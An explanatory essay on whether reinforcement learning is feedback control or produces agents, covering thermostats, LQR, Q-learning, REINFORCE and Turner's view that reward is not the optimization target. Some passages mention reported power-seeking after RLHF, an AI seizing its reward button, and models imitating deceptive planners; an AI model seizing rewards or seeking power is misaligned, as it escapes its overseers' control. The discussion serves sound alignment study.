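# Thermostats and agents: is reinforcement learning a feedback controller or an adaptive agent?

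## Controllers, policies and agents: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, fly drones and move robot arms, and AI companies use it to refine the language models behind chatbots. RL researchers call the learner an "agent". Control engineers also build machines that take in measurements and respond with actions, such as the devices that regulated steam engines in the eighteenth century, and they call such a machine a "controller". People disagree about which word better fits the products of RL, partly because those who use the same word often mean different parts of the system.

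### The thermostat as a feedback controller

A feedback controller measures a quantity and acts to bring it closer to a target, or to limit a penalty that builds up over time. The usual teaching example is the household thermostat. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini's engineering textbook, describes a house on a night when it is 50°F outside. At 6 a.m. the target temperature, or setpoint, steps up from 55°F to 65°F. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room temperature, and the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get the error. While the room is too cold, the controller keeps the gas valve open and the furnace burning. The furnace is the actuator, the part that can change the measured quantity. It shuts off when the room rises slightly above 65°F and lights again when heat loss through the walls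 brings the room slightly below 65°F.

Engineers call this a closed loop, because the effect of each action comes back as the next measurement. An open-loop device, such as a boiler on a timer, acts without measuring the result. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini put numbers on the difference with a simplified car, in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph:

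y = 10(u − 0.5w)

Here y is the speed, u the throttle angle and w the grade in percent. An open-loop cruise control sets u = r/10 for a desired speed r and never consults the speedometer. At a setting of 65 mph it is exactly right on the flat and drops to 60 mph on a 1% hill. A closed-loop cruise control sets u = 10(r − y), so that the throttle depends on the error. Putting that into the car's equation gives

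y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. The tradeoff is a small standing error, since the car settles at about 64.4 mph on the flat.

Suppose the engine then weakens, so that a degree of throttle adds only 9 mph. The open-loop car slows to 58.5 mph on the flat, while the closed-loop car slows by less than 0.1 mph. The closed-loop controller doesn't measure the hill or the engine's condition, and its formula doesn't change. So a system can compensate for an unmeasured change without learning anything.

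A larger multiplier shrinks the error, but because real cars respond with a delay, too large a multiplier can make the feedback loop unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because the microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. The loop also regulates the sensor's reading, which may differ from what the owner cares about. If the thermostat hangs near a roaring fireplace, the study stays cold. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini repeat a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer below 300 degrees and was found by his supervisor holding it under the cold tap.

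Some newer thermostats detect when people are at home and learn a temperature schedule from the pattern. Learning changes the setpoint, but these thermostats still hold the room at it using the same rule as older ones.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

RL divides time into steps. In the notation of Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, the program receives a state S_t at step t and selects an action A_t. One step later it receives a reward R_{t+1}, which is a single number, and a new state S_{t+1}. The quantity to maximise is the return, in the simplest case the sum of all rewards up to the final step T:

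G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is less than 1, so that the sum of rewards stays finite.

A state, in the strict sense, contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A program often receives only part of this information. Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a pedestrian who notices only part of what is happening on a busy street. Gureckis calls that part an observation. A policy is the rule that turns what a system has observed into its next action. It can be deterministic or assign a probability to each action.

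*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) presents the thermostat as an RL problem. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is +1 on each step when the room is within 2° of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is essentially random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, switching the heater on in a cold room earns more reward, and training may settle on the policy "on below 70°F, off otherwise". An engineer would have written the same rule by hand, so it is impossible to tell from the rule alone whether it was learned or designed.

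Much of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning translates term by term into that of control engineering. Sutton and Barto remark in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because their terms mean something to a wider audience. A policy corresponds to what engineers call a control law, which University of Illinois course notes define as the rule for mapping sensor signals to actuator signals.

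| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning | In the thermostat example |
|---|---|---|
| plant | environment | the house and its furnace |
| sensor signal | state or observation | the temperature reading |
| control signal | action | heater on or off |
| control law | policy | on below 70°F, off otherwise |
| setpoint or cost | reward | +1 within 2° of 70°F |

The error signal and the reward, in the last row, are the loosest match. An error signal of minus five degrees gives both the size of the miss and its direction. A reward of zero gives neither, and Gureckis compares reward to a grade, which shows a student how well the work went but not what to write instead. RL still fits within control theory, as a form of optimal control. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992) distinguish problems of following a reference trajectory from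 problems of optimal control, where the aim is to maximise or minimise some overall measure of the system's behaviour, with or without a reference to follow.

Because rewards can come late, many RL methods also estimate a value for each state, which is the return to expect from that state onward. Heating a freezing room brings no reward for the first few minutes, but it leads to states that do, and the value estimate reflects this. Methods that learn from trial and error alone are model-free. Model-based methods add a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for a given action, and use it to plan. In their textbook's *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define planning as choosing a course of action by considering possible future situations before they happen, and they describe model-free learning as "almost the opposite of planning". However, "model-free" describes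 only the training method, so a large neural network trained this way may or may not learn to plan internally. Sutton and Barto's definition of a policy allows for both, since it includes lookup tables and extensive search.

### Two loops

Standard RL consists of one loop inside another. In outline, with θ standing for the policy's adjustable parameters:

```
repeat until training ends:              # outer loop
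    s = starting state
    record = empty
    repeat until the episode ends:       # inner loop
        a = policy(s, θ)
        s_next, r = environment(s, a)
        add (s, a, r) to record
        s = s_next
    θ = update(θ, record)
```

In the inner loop, the policy acts on the environment and the environment returns a new state. In the outer loop, the results change the policy. The training process includes both loops. Some algorithms update the policy's parameters θ after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. This interleaves the loops, but choosing an action and changing a parameter remain separate operations.

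When training ends, developers usually switch off the outer loop and deploy a frozen policy, whose parameters θ no longer change. The policy may still have a memory, and a language model reads a context that fills up with earlier events, so the policy's responses can shift as it runs, which is called runtime adaptation.

To see the difference between the loops, suppose the heater in Lambert's trained thermostat is replaced with an air conditioner on the same switch. The frozen rule switches the device on because the room is below 70°F, the room gets colder, and the rule keeps the device on. Feedback easily compensated for the hill and the weak engine, but it cannot correct this on its own because the action now has the opposite effect. If the outer loop is still running, the rewards fall to zero and stay there until there has been enough exploration for the updates to reverse the rule.

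"Is RL a controller or an agent?" is therefore at least two questions. The first is whether the frozen policy only responds to each observation by a fixed rule or does something more. The second is about the training process, which also takes a measurement (the return) and acts on it, by changing the policy's parameters. A person can consistently answer "controller" to one and "agent" to the other.

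Textbook vocabulary makes the two loops easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto define the agent as "the learner and decision maker", which covers both. After training, only the decision maker remains, but people commonly still call it an agent. Sutton and Barto treat evolutionary methods separately. These methods run many unchanging policies, keep the best, and vary them at random for the next round. Like many organisms with inherited skills, policies found this way need not learn anything during their lifetimes.

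The inner loop can almost disappear when a language model is being trained. RL from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model according to a learned estimate of what people prefer. In its standard form, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one completion. The completion receives a single reward and does not affect the next prompt, so the model has no consequences of its action to react to. Once the model holds a conversation or operates software, its outputs do affect what it reads next, which closes the inner loop.

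### Where "purpose" and "agent" came from

The idea that a feedback device has a purpose is older than RL. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where a plane would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

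They classified behaviour by how an object's outputs relate to its inputs, without considering its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, and held that all such behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that restrain the object from overshooting. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion leads to no final condition. They also divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba is non-predictive because it follows the source it reacts to.

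By this scheme, a thermostat with its furnace is purposeful and non-predictive. The authors conceded that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague". Their classification also has no category for learning, which is a bigger gap for the present question. It sorts behaviour by what happens in the inner loop, so it puts a trained rule and a hand-written one in the same category.

"Agent" became the standard word in AI in the 1990s. Russell and Norvig (1995) organised their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, around it. They define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, and a rational agent as one that does so successfully by some performance measure. Some people at the time found such definitions too broad, and Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a stricter one to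 exclude ordinary software. Under their definition, an autonomous agent senses and acts on its environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A thermostat still meets this definition if holding a setpoint counts as an agenda.

These textbooks also do not treat "agent" and "controller" as opposing terms. In Poole and Mackworth's *Agents and Environments*, part of another AI textbook, an agent consists of a body and a controller, and the body includes the sensors and actuators. Sutton and Barto assign a robot's motors and sensing hardware to the environment, so what they call the agent is roughly what Poole and Mackworth call the agent's controller. A frozen policy and a thermostat are both agents in the loose textbook sense, so the disagreement is over narrower senses of the word.

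### Four views, and what hangs on them

Four positions recur in the literature:

- RL is feedback control: training is a way of designing a controller when nobody has an exact model of the plant, and the trained policy is that controller.
- A trained policy is an agent only if it plans, choosing each action by predicting and comparing what several candidates would bring about.
- The training process is the agent, because it is the part that would produce different behaviour if actions had different effects, and the frozen policy is its output.
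- The answer depends on how the system is described, and "agent" is the right word wherever it helps people to predict what the system will do, a position that Daniel Dennett and John McCarthy both illustrated with thermostats.

The choice among them changes what one expects of a system in situations it was not trained on. Anyone who treats a policy as a fixed controller will want to know the conditions in which its rule works, and will expect it to keep applying the rule outside them, as the thermostat does with the air conditioner. A policy that plans might do better there, if its model of the world reflects that the switch now cools the room. It might also reach its goal by a route that never came up in training and that nobody thought to test. The people responsible for it would therefore need to know what the goal is, and could infer less than they might hope from its good behaviour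 in familiar conditions.

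## The view that reinforcement learning is feedback control

Three of RL's pioneers, Sutton and two colleagues, argued that RL is a kind of control in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. They presented the paper to control engineers at the American Control Conference in 1991 and published it the following year in the magazine *IEEE Control Systems*. The paper addresses how control engineers should view RL, and each technical term in its title gives part of the answer.

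### Direct, adaptive, optimal

Control means manipulating the input of a dynamical system so that the system behaves as specified. A dynamical system is anything whose next condition depends on its present condition and the input it receives, such as a room, a robot or a chemical plant.

"Optimal" means that RL problems involve optimising an overall measure of performance rather than following a reference, which engineers call tracking. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a walking robot. It may be impossible to write down each limb's path in advance, but it is easy to say that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and not damage itself. They point out that finding the path may be the most important part of the problem.

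The two kinds of problem also differ in what counts as success. A tracking controller has met its goal when its error is zero. An optimal controller may leave an error in place because removing it would worsen overall performance. It may also have no fixed target to reach, as when a plant is run to maximise yield.

An adaptive controller changes its rule in response to what happens while it runs. Engineers use adaptive methods when they lack a detailed and accurate model of the system. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to the 1960s, when engineers built controllers that retuned themselves for high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. These machines seemed to behave "intelligently", which led to optimism similar to today's.

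"Direct" means that the method improves the control rule without building a model of the system. An indirect method uses the data to estimate a model, then computes a control rule from it. For a thermostat, a direct method would estimate how good it is to switch on the heater at each temperature, while an indirect method would estimate how many degrees a minute of heating adds. RL researchers draw a similar distinction between model-free and model-based methods.

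In 1992 most adaptive methods dealt with tracking. The few for optimal control were nearly all indirect, and they had to recompute the best rule from the revised model at every step. This takes little computation for linear tracking problems, so a direct method gains little there. It takes a great deal for nonlinear optimal control, where Sutton and colleagues thought RL would be useful. They also accepted less direct methods, such as Sutton's Dyna, which learns from real experience, uses that experience to update a model, and then learns from imaginary experience that the model generates.

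### The best rule for a heated room

A room with a heat pump gives an optimal control problem small enough to solve by hand. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its setpoint, so that x is negative when the room is too cold. Let u be the number of degrees the pump adds in one time step, with negative values for cooling. The room is perfectly insulated, so the deviation stays the same if the pump does nothing. With x′ for the deviation one step later:

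x′ = x + u

cost per step = x² + u²

The first term of the cost penalises discomfort and the second penalises effort. The aim is to minimise the total cost over an unlimited future. Engineers call a problem with linear dynamics and squared costs a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes the LQR as perhaps the simplest and best-studied problem in optimal control.

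Correcting the whole deviation at once, with u = −x, costs 2x² and ends the matter. Doing nothing costs x² on every step forever. The best rule is somewhere in between, and dynamic programming finds it by treating the cost from now on as this step's cost plus the cost from the next step on. Doubling the deviation quadruples every cost, so the lowest achievable total must have the form Px² for some number P. Therefore:

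Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

The expression in brackets is a parabola in u. Its slope, 2u + 2P(x + u), is zero when

u = −[P/(1 + P)]x

Putting this back into the equation and dividing by x² gives

P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0

This is the room's version of the Riccati equation, which engineers solve to find optimal rules for linear systems. A total of squared costs can't be negative, so P is the positive root, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The optimal rule is then

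u = −0.618x

If the room starts 5 degrees too cold, the pump adds 3.1 degrees on the first step and 1.2 on the second, which leaves the room 0.7 degrees below the setpoint. The total cost is about 40.5, compared with 50 for correcting all 5 degrees in one step.

Engineers call this kind of rule a proportional controller, because the action is the error times a fixed number, called the gain. The closed-loop cruise control, which set the throttle to ten times the speed error, was another. An optimal policy trained on this room would also be a proportional controller, with the usual weakness that a steady disturbance keeps it away from the setpoint. If the insulation fails and the room loses one degree per step, the temperature settles about 1.6 degrees below the setpoint, because the error must be that large for the rule to supply enough heat to balance the loss.

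The gain of 0.618 follows from weighting discomfort and effort equally. If effort counts ten times as much, the same derivation gives a gain of 0.27, and if it counts a tenth as much, 0.92. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) says the main change optimal control makes to an engineer's work is that the engineer adjusts the cost function until the computed controller behaves well, instead of fixing the controller's form and tuning its gains. He notes that RL researchers do the same and call it "reward shaping".

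### Reaching the same rule from data

The derivation used the equation x′ = x + u. An RL program doesn't have that equation and can only try an action and measure the cost and the next deviation. In the early 1990s, Bradtke's *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* showed how a program can find the optimal gain from these measurements alone.

His method estimates a Q-function. Q(x, u) is the total cost of taking action u at deviation x and following the current rule from then on. For a linear system with squared costs, it always has the form

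Q(x, u) = h₁x² + h₂xu + h₃u²

so the program has three unknown numbers to find. Each trial gives one equation, because the cost of acting now must equal the cost just paid plus the cost of continuing under the current rule. Suppose the current rule is u = −0.5x. Three trials in the room are enough:

| Deviation | Action | Cost | Next deviation | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5h₂ − 0.25h₃ = 1 |
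| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.75h₃ = 1 |

The solution is h₁ = h₃ = 8/3 and h₂ = 10/3. For any x, the action with the lowest Q is u = −(h₂/2h₃)x, which gives a better rule, u = −0.625x. Evaluating the new rule with the same three trials and improving it once more gives u = −0.618x, which matches the Riccati solution to three decimal places. Alternately evaluating and improving a rule in this way is called policy iteration. The calculation used data generated by the room's equation, but not the equation itself.

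Bradtke gives a version for systems with many state variables, which fits the Q-function to a stream of noise-free data and improves the control rule at regular intervals. He states a theorem, whose proof he attributes to a companion paper with Ydstie and Barto, that the algorithm converges to the optimal controller if the control input can steer the system, the starting rule already keeps the system stable, and the program adds enough variation to its actions. He tested the algorithm on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables, where the Q-function has 231 unknown parameters. After eight improvements, the rule matched the optimal controller to within the computer's numerical precision.

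Standard Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is designed to learn the Q-function of the best rule directly, without evaluating a series of worse ones. Bradtke applied it to this same room with a discount factor of 0.9 and found two solutions it can converge to. One is correct and gives a gain of 0.588, slightly smaller than before because later discomfort counts for less. The other gives the rule u = +1.70x, which heats a room that is already too warm and makes any deviation 2.7 times larger on each step. The algorithm converges to whichever solution its initial estimates are close to.

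The "linearization principle" in Recht's *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies here: a learning algorithm that does crazy things on linear models will also do crazy things on complex nonlinear ones. The successful result also depends on the assumption in Bradtke's proof that the fitted function has exactly the same form as the true Q-function. One can arrange this for a linear room but not for a neural network playing Go. RL can therefore literally design the engineer's controller for linear systems, but for deep networks the claim is only that training addresses the same kind of problem, with no assurance that it succeeds.

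### The training process as a second feedback loop

So far the controller has been the policy, in the inner loop. The outer loop, which changes the policy or the estimates behind it, is also a feedback system. Sutton and colleagues write the Q-learning update for rewards as

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)]

where a is the action taken, r the reward, γ the discount factor and x′ the next state, and the maximum is over the possible next actions b. The quantity in square brackets is a temporal-difference error, or TD error. It is the difference between two estimates of the same return, one from before the action and one from just after, when the program has seen one real reward and the state that followed. The update moves the old estimate a fraction β of the way towards the new one. Sutton and colleagues call the β values a "gain sequence", which is a control engineer's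 term.

Suppose a program assigns a value of 5 to turning the heater on at 62°F. It turns the heater on and receives no reward because the room is still too cold. At the new temperature, the best action has a value of 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the error is 2.2. With a learning rate β of 0.1, the program raises the old value to 5.22. If we compare this to a thermostat, the old estimate is the reading, the new estimate is the reference, and the update to the stored value is the action. This outer loop regulates the accuracy of predictions, and it affects the room only by changing what the policy does.

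Unlike a thermostat's setpoint, the reference contains the program's own estimates and changes when they do. Zero error therefore shows only that the estimates agree with one another and with the observed rewards. Both of Bradtke's solutions for the room bring the TD error to zero, including the one that produces a runaway heater.

Control engineers had built outer loops of this kind before RL. In model-reference adaptive control, which Vernade and colleagues set beside RL, the designer specifies a reference model that responds in the desired way. The controller compares the real system with the reference model and uses the difference, e, to adjust its own parameters. In the simplest case the adjustment is

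Θ_next = Θ − Γω Bᵀ P e

Here Θ is the error in the controller's parameters, Γ sets the size of the adjustment, ω contains the current signals, and B describes the direction in which the control input pushes the system. P is a matrix that the designer computes from the reference model to keep the loop stable. The true parameters cancel out when the controller applies the rule, so the rule works without them. Vernade and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated joint whose friction drops suddenly, from a damping value of 10 to 0.1. The gains changed rapidly when the friction dropped, and the joint kept following its reference signal.

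Both updates multiply an error by a gain and use the product to change parameters. However, an adaptive controller usually keeps its outer loop running in service, whereas RL developers usually switch theirs off at deployment. "Adaptive" in the 1992 title therefore describes the training process, but the resulting frozen policy is a controller that no longer adapts in that sense.

Engineers can also combine RL with adaptive control. Vernade and colleagues use a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, in which an RL policy makes the high-level decisions and adaptive controllers handle low-level joint movement. RL alone can learn to make the robot run fast without a reference movement to copy. They report that the combined version performs well and keeps adjusting to changes in the robot's mechanics.

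### Where control theorists place RL

Recht has held a version of the control view for years. In his slides *reinforcement learning through the optimization lens*, he defines RL as the study of how to use past data to improve the future manipulation of a dynamical system, then adds the words "Control Theory!". On the next slide, he attributes the difference between the fields to "disciplinary biases", since control engineers start from models and continuous quantities, while RL researchers start from data and discrete ones.

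His lecture notes from a 2026 graduate seminar take the same position. *You Play to Win the Game* (Recht, 2026) describes decision problems as a repeated game in which a decision-maker sees some information, acts and receives a score. If the game has infinitely many rounds and each state depends only on the last state and the moves made there, he calls it "stochastic optimal control or reinforcement learning", with no distinction between the two. In April, he wrote in *Reticulating Splines* (Recht, 2026) that RL for robotics "is still optimal control", because it minimises a designed cost subject to the dynamics. In his account, the change is that researchers now leave the equations of motion to a simulator instead of writing them down. He also traces backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, to a method that Arthur Bryson developed for optimal control in 1962.

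Other researchers agree that the two fields share a problem but put more weight on the differences. Vernade and colleagues, who include specialists from both fields, say that RL and control share the task of designing "a controller, or *policy*" that drives a system towards a goal. But RL researchers seek the best average score and have mostly worked in simulators, where a crash does no damage. Control engineers work on physical plants and often treat optimality as a luxury to pursue after establishing that the system is stable.

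Recht does not offer the classification as praise or reassurance. In *You Play to Win the Game*, he complains that optimal control uses feedback for the very narrow reason that a decision-maker with more information can achieve a lower cost. Engineers also use feedback to reject disturbances and recover from failure, and a designer who thinks only about cost may overlook those purposes. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) argues that exact solutions are out of reach for nearly every optimal control problem more complicated than LQR, and that even LQR becomes fragile when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. Someone who approximates can't be sure they have solved the original problem, and Recht writes of a supposed superintelligent optimiser, "What it's actually doing is anyone's guess."

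### Can a reward replace an error signal?

One objection to the control view is that reinforcement learning is searching rather than regulating. A reward is only a score, without the direction that an error signal gives, so the program has to try things and see how they score. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* contrasts such scores with written criticism, which can explicitly suggest a direction of improvement.

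The lack of a setpoint isn't a serious problem for the control view, because optimal control never required one. It is more serious that the scores don't show which way to correct, but a Q-function largely makes up for this. With the numbers from the first round of trials, at 5 degrees below the setpoint and with the pump idle, the estimated cost falls as u rises, reaching its minimum at u = 3.1. The program therefore has a signed correction of a definite size, obtained from a series of bare scores.

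It could do so only because the three trials included different actions. If the program had followed u = −0.5x every time, it would have learned the cost of that rule and nothing about the alternatives. Bradtke's algorithm therefore has to add random variation to its actions. Adaptive control has the same requirement, called persistent excitation, that inputs vary enough to reveal the unknown parameters. Vernade and colleagues compare it to RL's tradeoff between exploring and exploiting, but note that many adaptive controllers track well without it. This may be partly because their designers supply some of the missing information. In the model-reference scheme above, they assume that B, the direction in which each input pushes, is known. Unlike a thermostat, which never experiments, a Q-learning program has to discover this direction by trying different inputs.

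The training process therefore does something that ordinary thermostats don't, but this doesn't put it outside control engineering. Sutton and colleagues observe that the principle of strengthening whatever leads to a satisfactory result was already fundamental to adaptive controllers that work by perturbing their own parameters.

### What does "controller" rule out?

A harder objection is that a policy might come to contain a model of the world or a learning procedure of its own. Training rewards the policy for its results, however it produces them, and a neural network with memory can in principle carry out a very wide range of computations. A comment in the online discussion *I was under the impression that PPO was a recently invented algorithm* describes evolution as a simple trial-and-error algorithm that produced animals able to learn by trial and error during their lives, which in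 turn produced models of the world. If an animal with such models is still a "controller", the word applies to a driver as much as to a cruise control.

Defenders of the control view use "controller" for anything whose job is to turn measurements into actions that keep some cost low. This excludes a boiler on a timer, which doesn't measure temperature, and it fits a language model badly while RLHF is training it on single replies, because there is almost no inner loop. A controller can also plan. In model predictive control, an established engineering method, the controller uses a model of the system to plan its next actions, and Recht mentions in *Reticulating Splines* that many people would like to run simulators on board robots for this purpose.

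This reply protects the view from refutation but makes it much less informative than people hope. For the heated room, LQR theory shows that the optimal controller is a single multiplication, so an engineer can predict its response to any temperature. No comparable theorem describes the inside of a large network. Sutton and colleagues' argument supports calling a trained network a controller, but not the further claim that the network is simple or that it only reacts.

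### Feedback control as a theory of the brain

The question of how far the idea of feedback applies also comes up in psychology. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes that the brain is largely a collection of feedback loops. Each loop, or "governor", monitors one quantity, such as energy stores, and sends an error signal when that quantity is out of range. The governors then compete to control what the person does.

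Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, accepts part of this view. He agrees that feedback control is real and important in the brain, and gives the example of a group of neurons involved in hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while signals from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons affect the feeling of hunger, tolerance of pain and how much energy the body uses to keep warm. Byrnes calls this feedback control, but he doubts that anyone could point to a clean setpoint or a single error signal in it.

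Byrnes rejects the idea that feedback loops explain the whole brain. People sometimes avoid drinking water now so that they won't need a toilet later, when the loop that responds to a full bladder has no error to correct yet. They also know many things, such as how to spell words, that don't belong to any one loop. Byrnes thinks the brain needs something like the value function of RL to evaluate plans by their expected consequences, and he treats feedback loops as one part of a larger system.

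His criticism works well against a theory built from thermostats, but less well against the position of Sutton and colleagues, because optimal control already includes value functions. A controller that minimises total future cost would also skip the drink if its state included the coming car journey.

Byrnes also disputes the blog's suggestion that AI systems built from feedback loops would be safer than ones that maximise reward. Maximising a quantity is mathematically the same as minimising its negative, so the wording doesn't show which system is safer. He thinks it matters more whether the goal is open-ended. The heated room has a best state, and once the room reaches it, the optimal controller does nothing more. A system meant to make as much money as possible has no such state, although it is equally correct to call it an optimal controller.

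## The view that a trained policy is an agent only if it plans

A heat pump that multiplies the temperature error by a fixed number and a driver who thinks about the road ahead are both controllers in the broad sense. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wants terms that distinguish them. He calls the product of RL training a policy, and calls a policy "agentic" only if it works by planning towards a goal that it represents internally.

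### The case for a neutral word

A trained language model consists of a network with fixed parameters and a procedure for picking words from its output. Together, these assign probabilities to the possible replies to any text. Turner calls this mapping a "policy", a term that implies nothing about how the network computes it. He compares calling it an agent to a detective calling a suspect "the criminal" before investigating.

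On this view, a trained policy can still count as an agent. Turner's example is a policy that searches three steps ahead for the actions it predicts will lead to the most diamonds. Someone would have to examine how the policy works to know that it plans, because a policy with a long list of reflexes might collect just as many diamonds.

Turner thinks people believe that RL produces agents largely because the field has always used the word "agent". Russell and Norvig organised their textbook around the word in 1995, well before deep learning, so it can't have been a conclusion about what RL does to large networks. Turner asks why anyone would expect RL to build more planning machinery into a 48-layer language model than training it to predict web text would.

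Turner looked for evidence that RL produces agents that plan, and found most of it weak. Developers use RL for video games and robots, where the tasks seem to call for autonomous action. RL can also train behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, but Turner thought this only meant that developers can give a training signal in more situations. In many RL algorithms, the policy's present behaviour determines its future training data. This might favour policies that look beyond the current step, but he called his thoughts on it vague. He was more open to a study that reported more power-seeking in language models after RLHF, although he had only skimmed it. He also saw some evidence in animals, which seem to learn by something like RL, since some humans clearly plan.

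Turner leaned towards the idea that RL combines abilities from earlier training into the pursuit of goals. He didn't think the evidence settled the matter, or that RL was much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network. A model trained only to predict human writing learns to imitate people who make plans and deceive each other, so it might behave like an agent before any RL.

Direct preference optimization also makes it harder to credit RL in particular with making a model an agent. It trains a model on people's choices between pairs of replies and has, in theory, the same optimal model as RLHF. In its basic form the model generates nothing during training, and many people don't class it as RL. If both methods produced the same model, training with RL couldn't be what made it an agent.

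Calling everything a policy also causes confusion with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these numbers to search through possible continuations, then chooses its move from the results. Researchers already call the network's move probabilities its policy, so one critic of Turner's proposal found it odd to use the same word for the whole program.

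A commenter replied that Sutton and Barto's definition of a policy includes extensive search. By that definition, AlphaZero as a whole is a policy that plans, and it contains a "reactive" policy that would play the move the network rates highest without searching. The critic would rather keep the word "agent" and remind people, when it matters, that RL agents don't necessarily plan. Both sides agree about what the program does, so this part of the dispute is about which terms are more convenient.

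### What a reward does to a policy

Turner's second argument, about goals, depends on the arithmetic of training. The simplest case is REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. PPO, a refinement of REINFORCE, became a standard method for training language models with RL.

Suppose a policy with parameters θ takes action a with probability π(a) and receives a reward R(a). Its average reward J is a sum over the possible actions:

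J = Σ π(a) R(a)

The training process needs the gradient of J, which is the direction of change in θ that increases J fastest. The reward for a given action doesn't depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

A program can't compute this directly, because the sum includes the rewards of actions it hasn't tried. But the gradient of a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

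This is an average over the actions that the policy actually takes. The program can therefore take one action, observe the reward, and change the parameters by

Δθ = α R(a) ∇log π(a)

where α is the step size. Any single step may point the wrong way, but on average the steps follow the gradient. When an episode contains many actions, R is the return for the whole episode, and the program adds together the ∇log π terms for all of them.

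Take a policy with two actions, A and B. Its only parameters are two scores, called logits, which both start at zero. The probability of A is

π(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

so each action starts with a probability of 0.50. If the policy happens to take A, then ∇log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 for A's logit and −π(B) = −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 1, the reward has the following effect:

| Reward for A | New logits (A, B) | New probability of A |
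|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 0.88 |

A reward of 1 with a step size of 2 would also have raised the probability to 0.88. The reward only scales the update, just as the step size does. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the update doesn't store it as a target. Few people would conclude that the policy's goal is a large step size, and Turner thinks the update alone gives them no better grounds for concluding that its goal is a large reward.

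The training process as a whole does favour higher rewards, although the policy it changes contains only two numbers. Suppose that action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 2. Taking A increases A's lead in logits by 1, and taking B reduces it by 2. While the two actions are equally likely, A's lead therefore falls by 0.5 per step on average. Programmers often subtract a baseline from the reward. If the baseline here is the average reward of 1.5, taking either action reduces A's lead by 0.5 and makes B more likely.

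### Whether reward becomes the policy's goal

In 2022 Turner concluded that "reward is not the optimization target" for policies trained by methods like REINFORCE and PPO. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Even if the AI later becomes able to predict what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has strengthened computations about trash and none about getting the button pressed.

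Turner argues that a policy selected for reward need not pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, including a clean floor. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced humans who mostly care about other things. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes a success metric, which provides feedback for learning, from a target state, which a system acts to bring about. Once training has stopped, the system can still choose actions to reach its target states, but the success metric no longer changes it.

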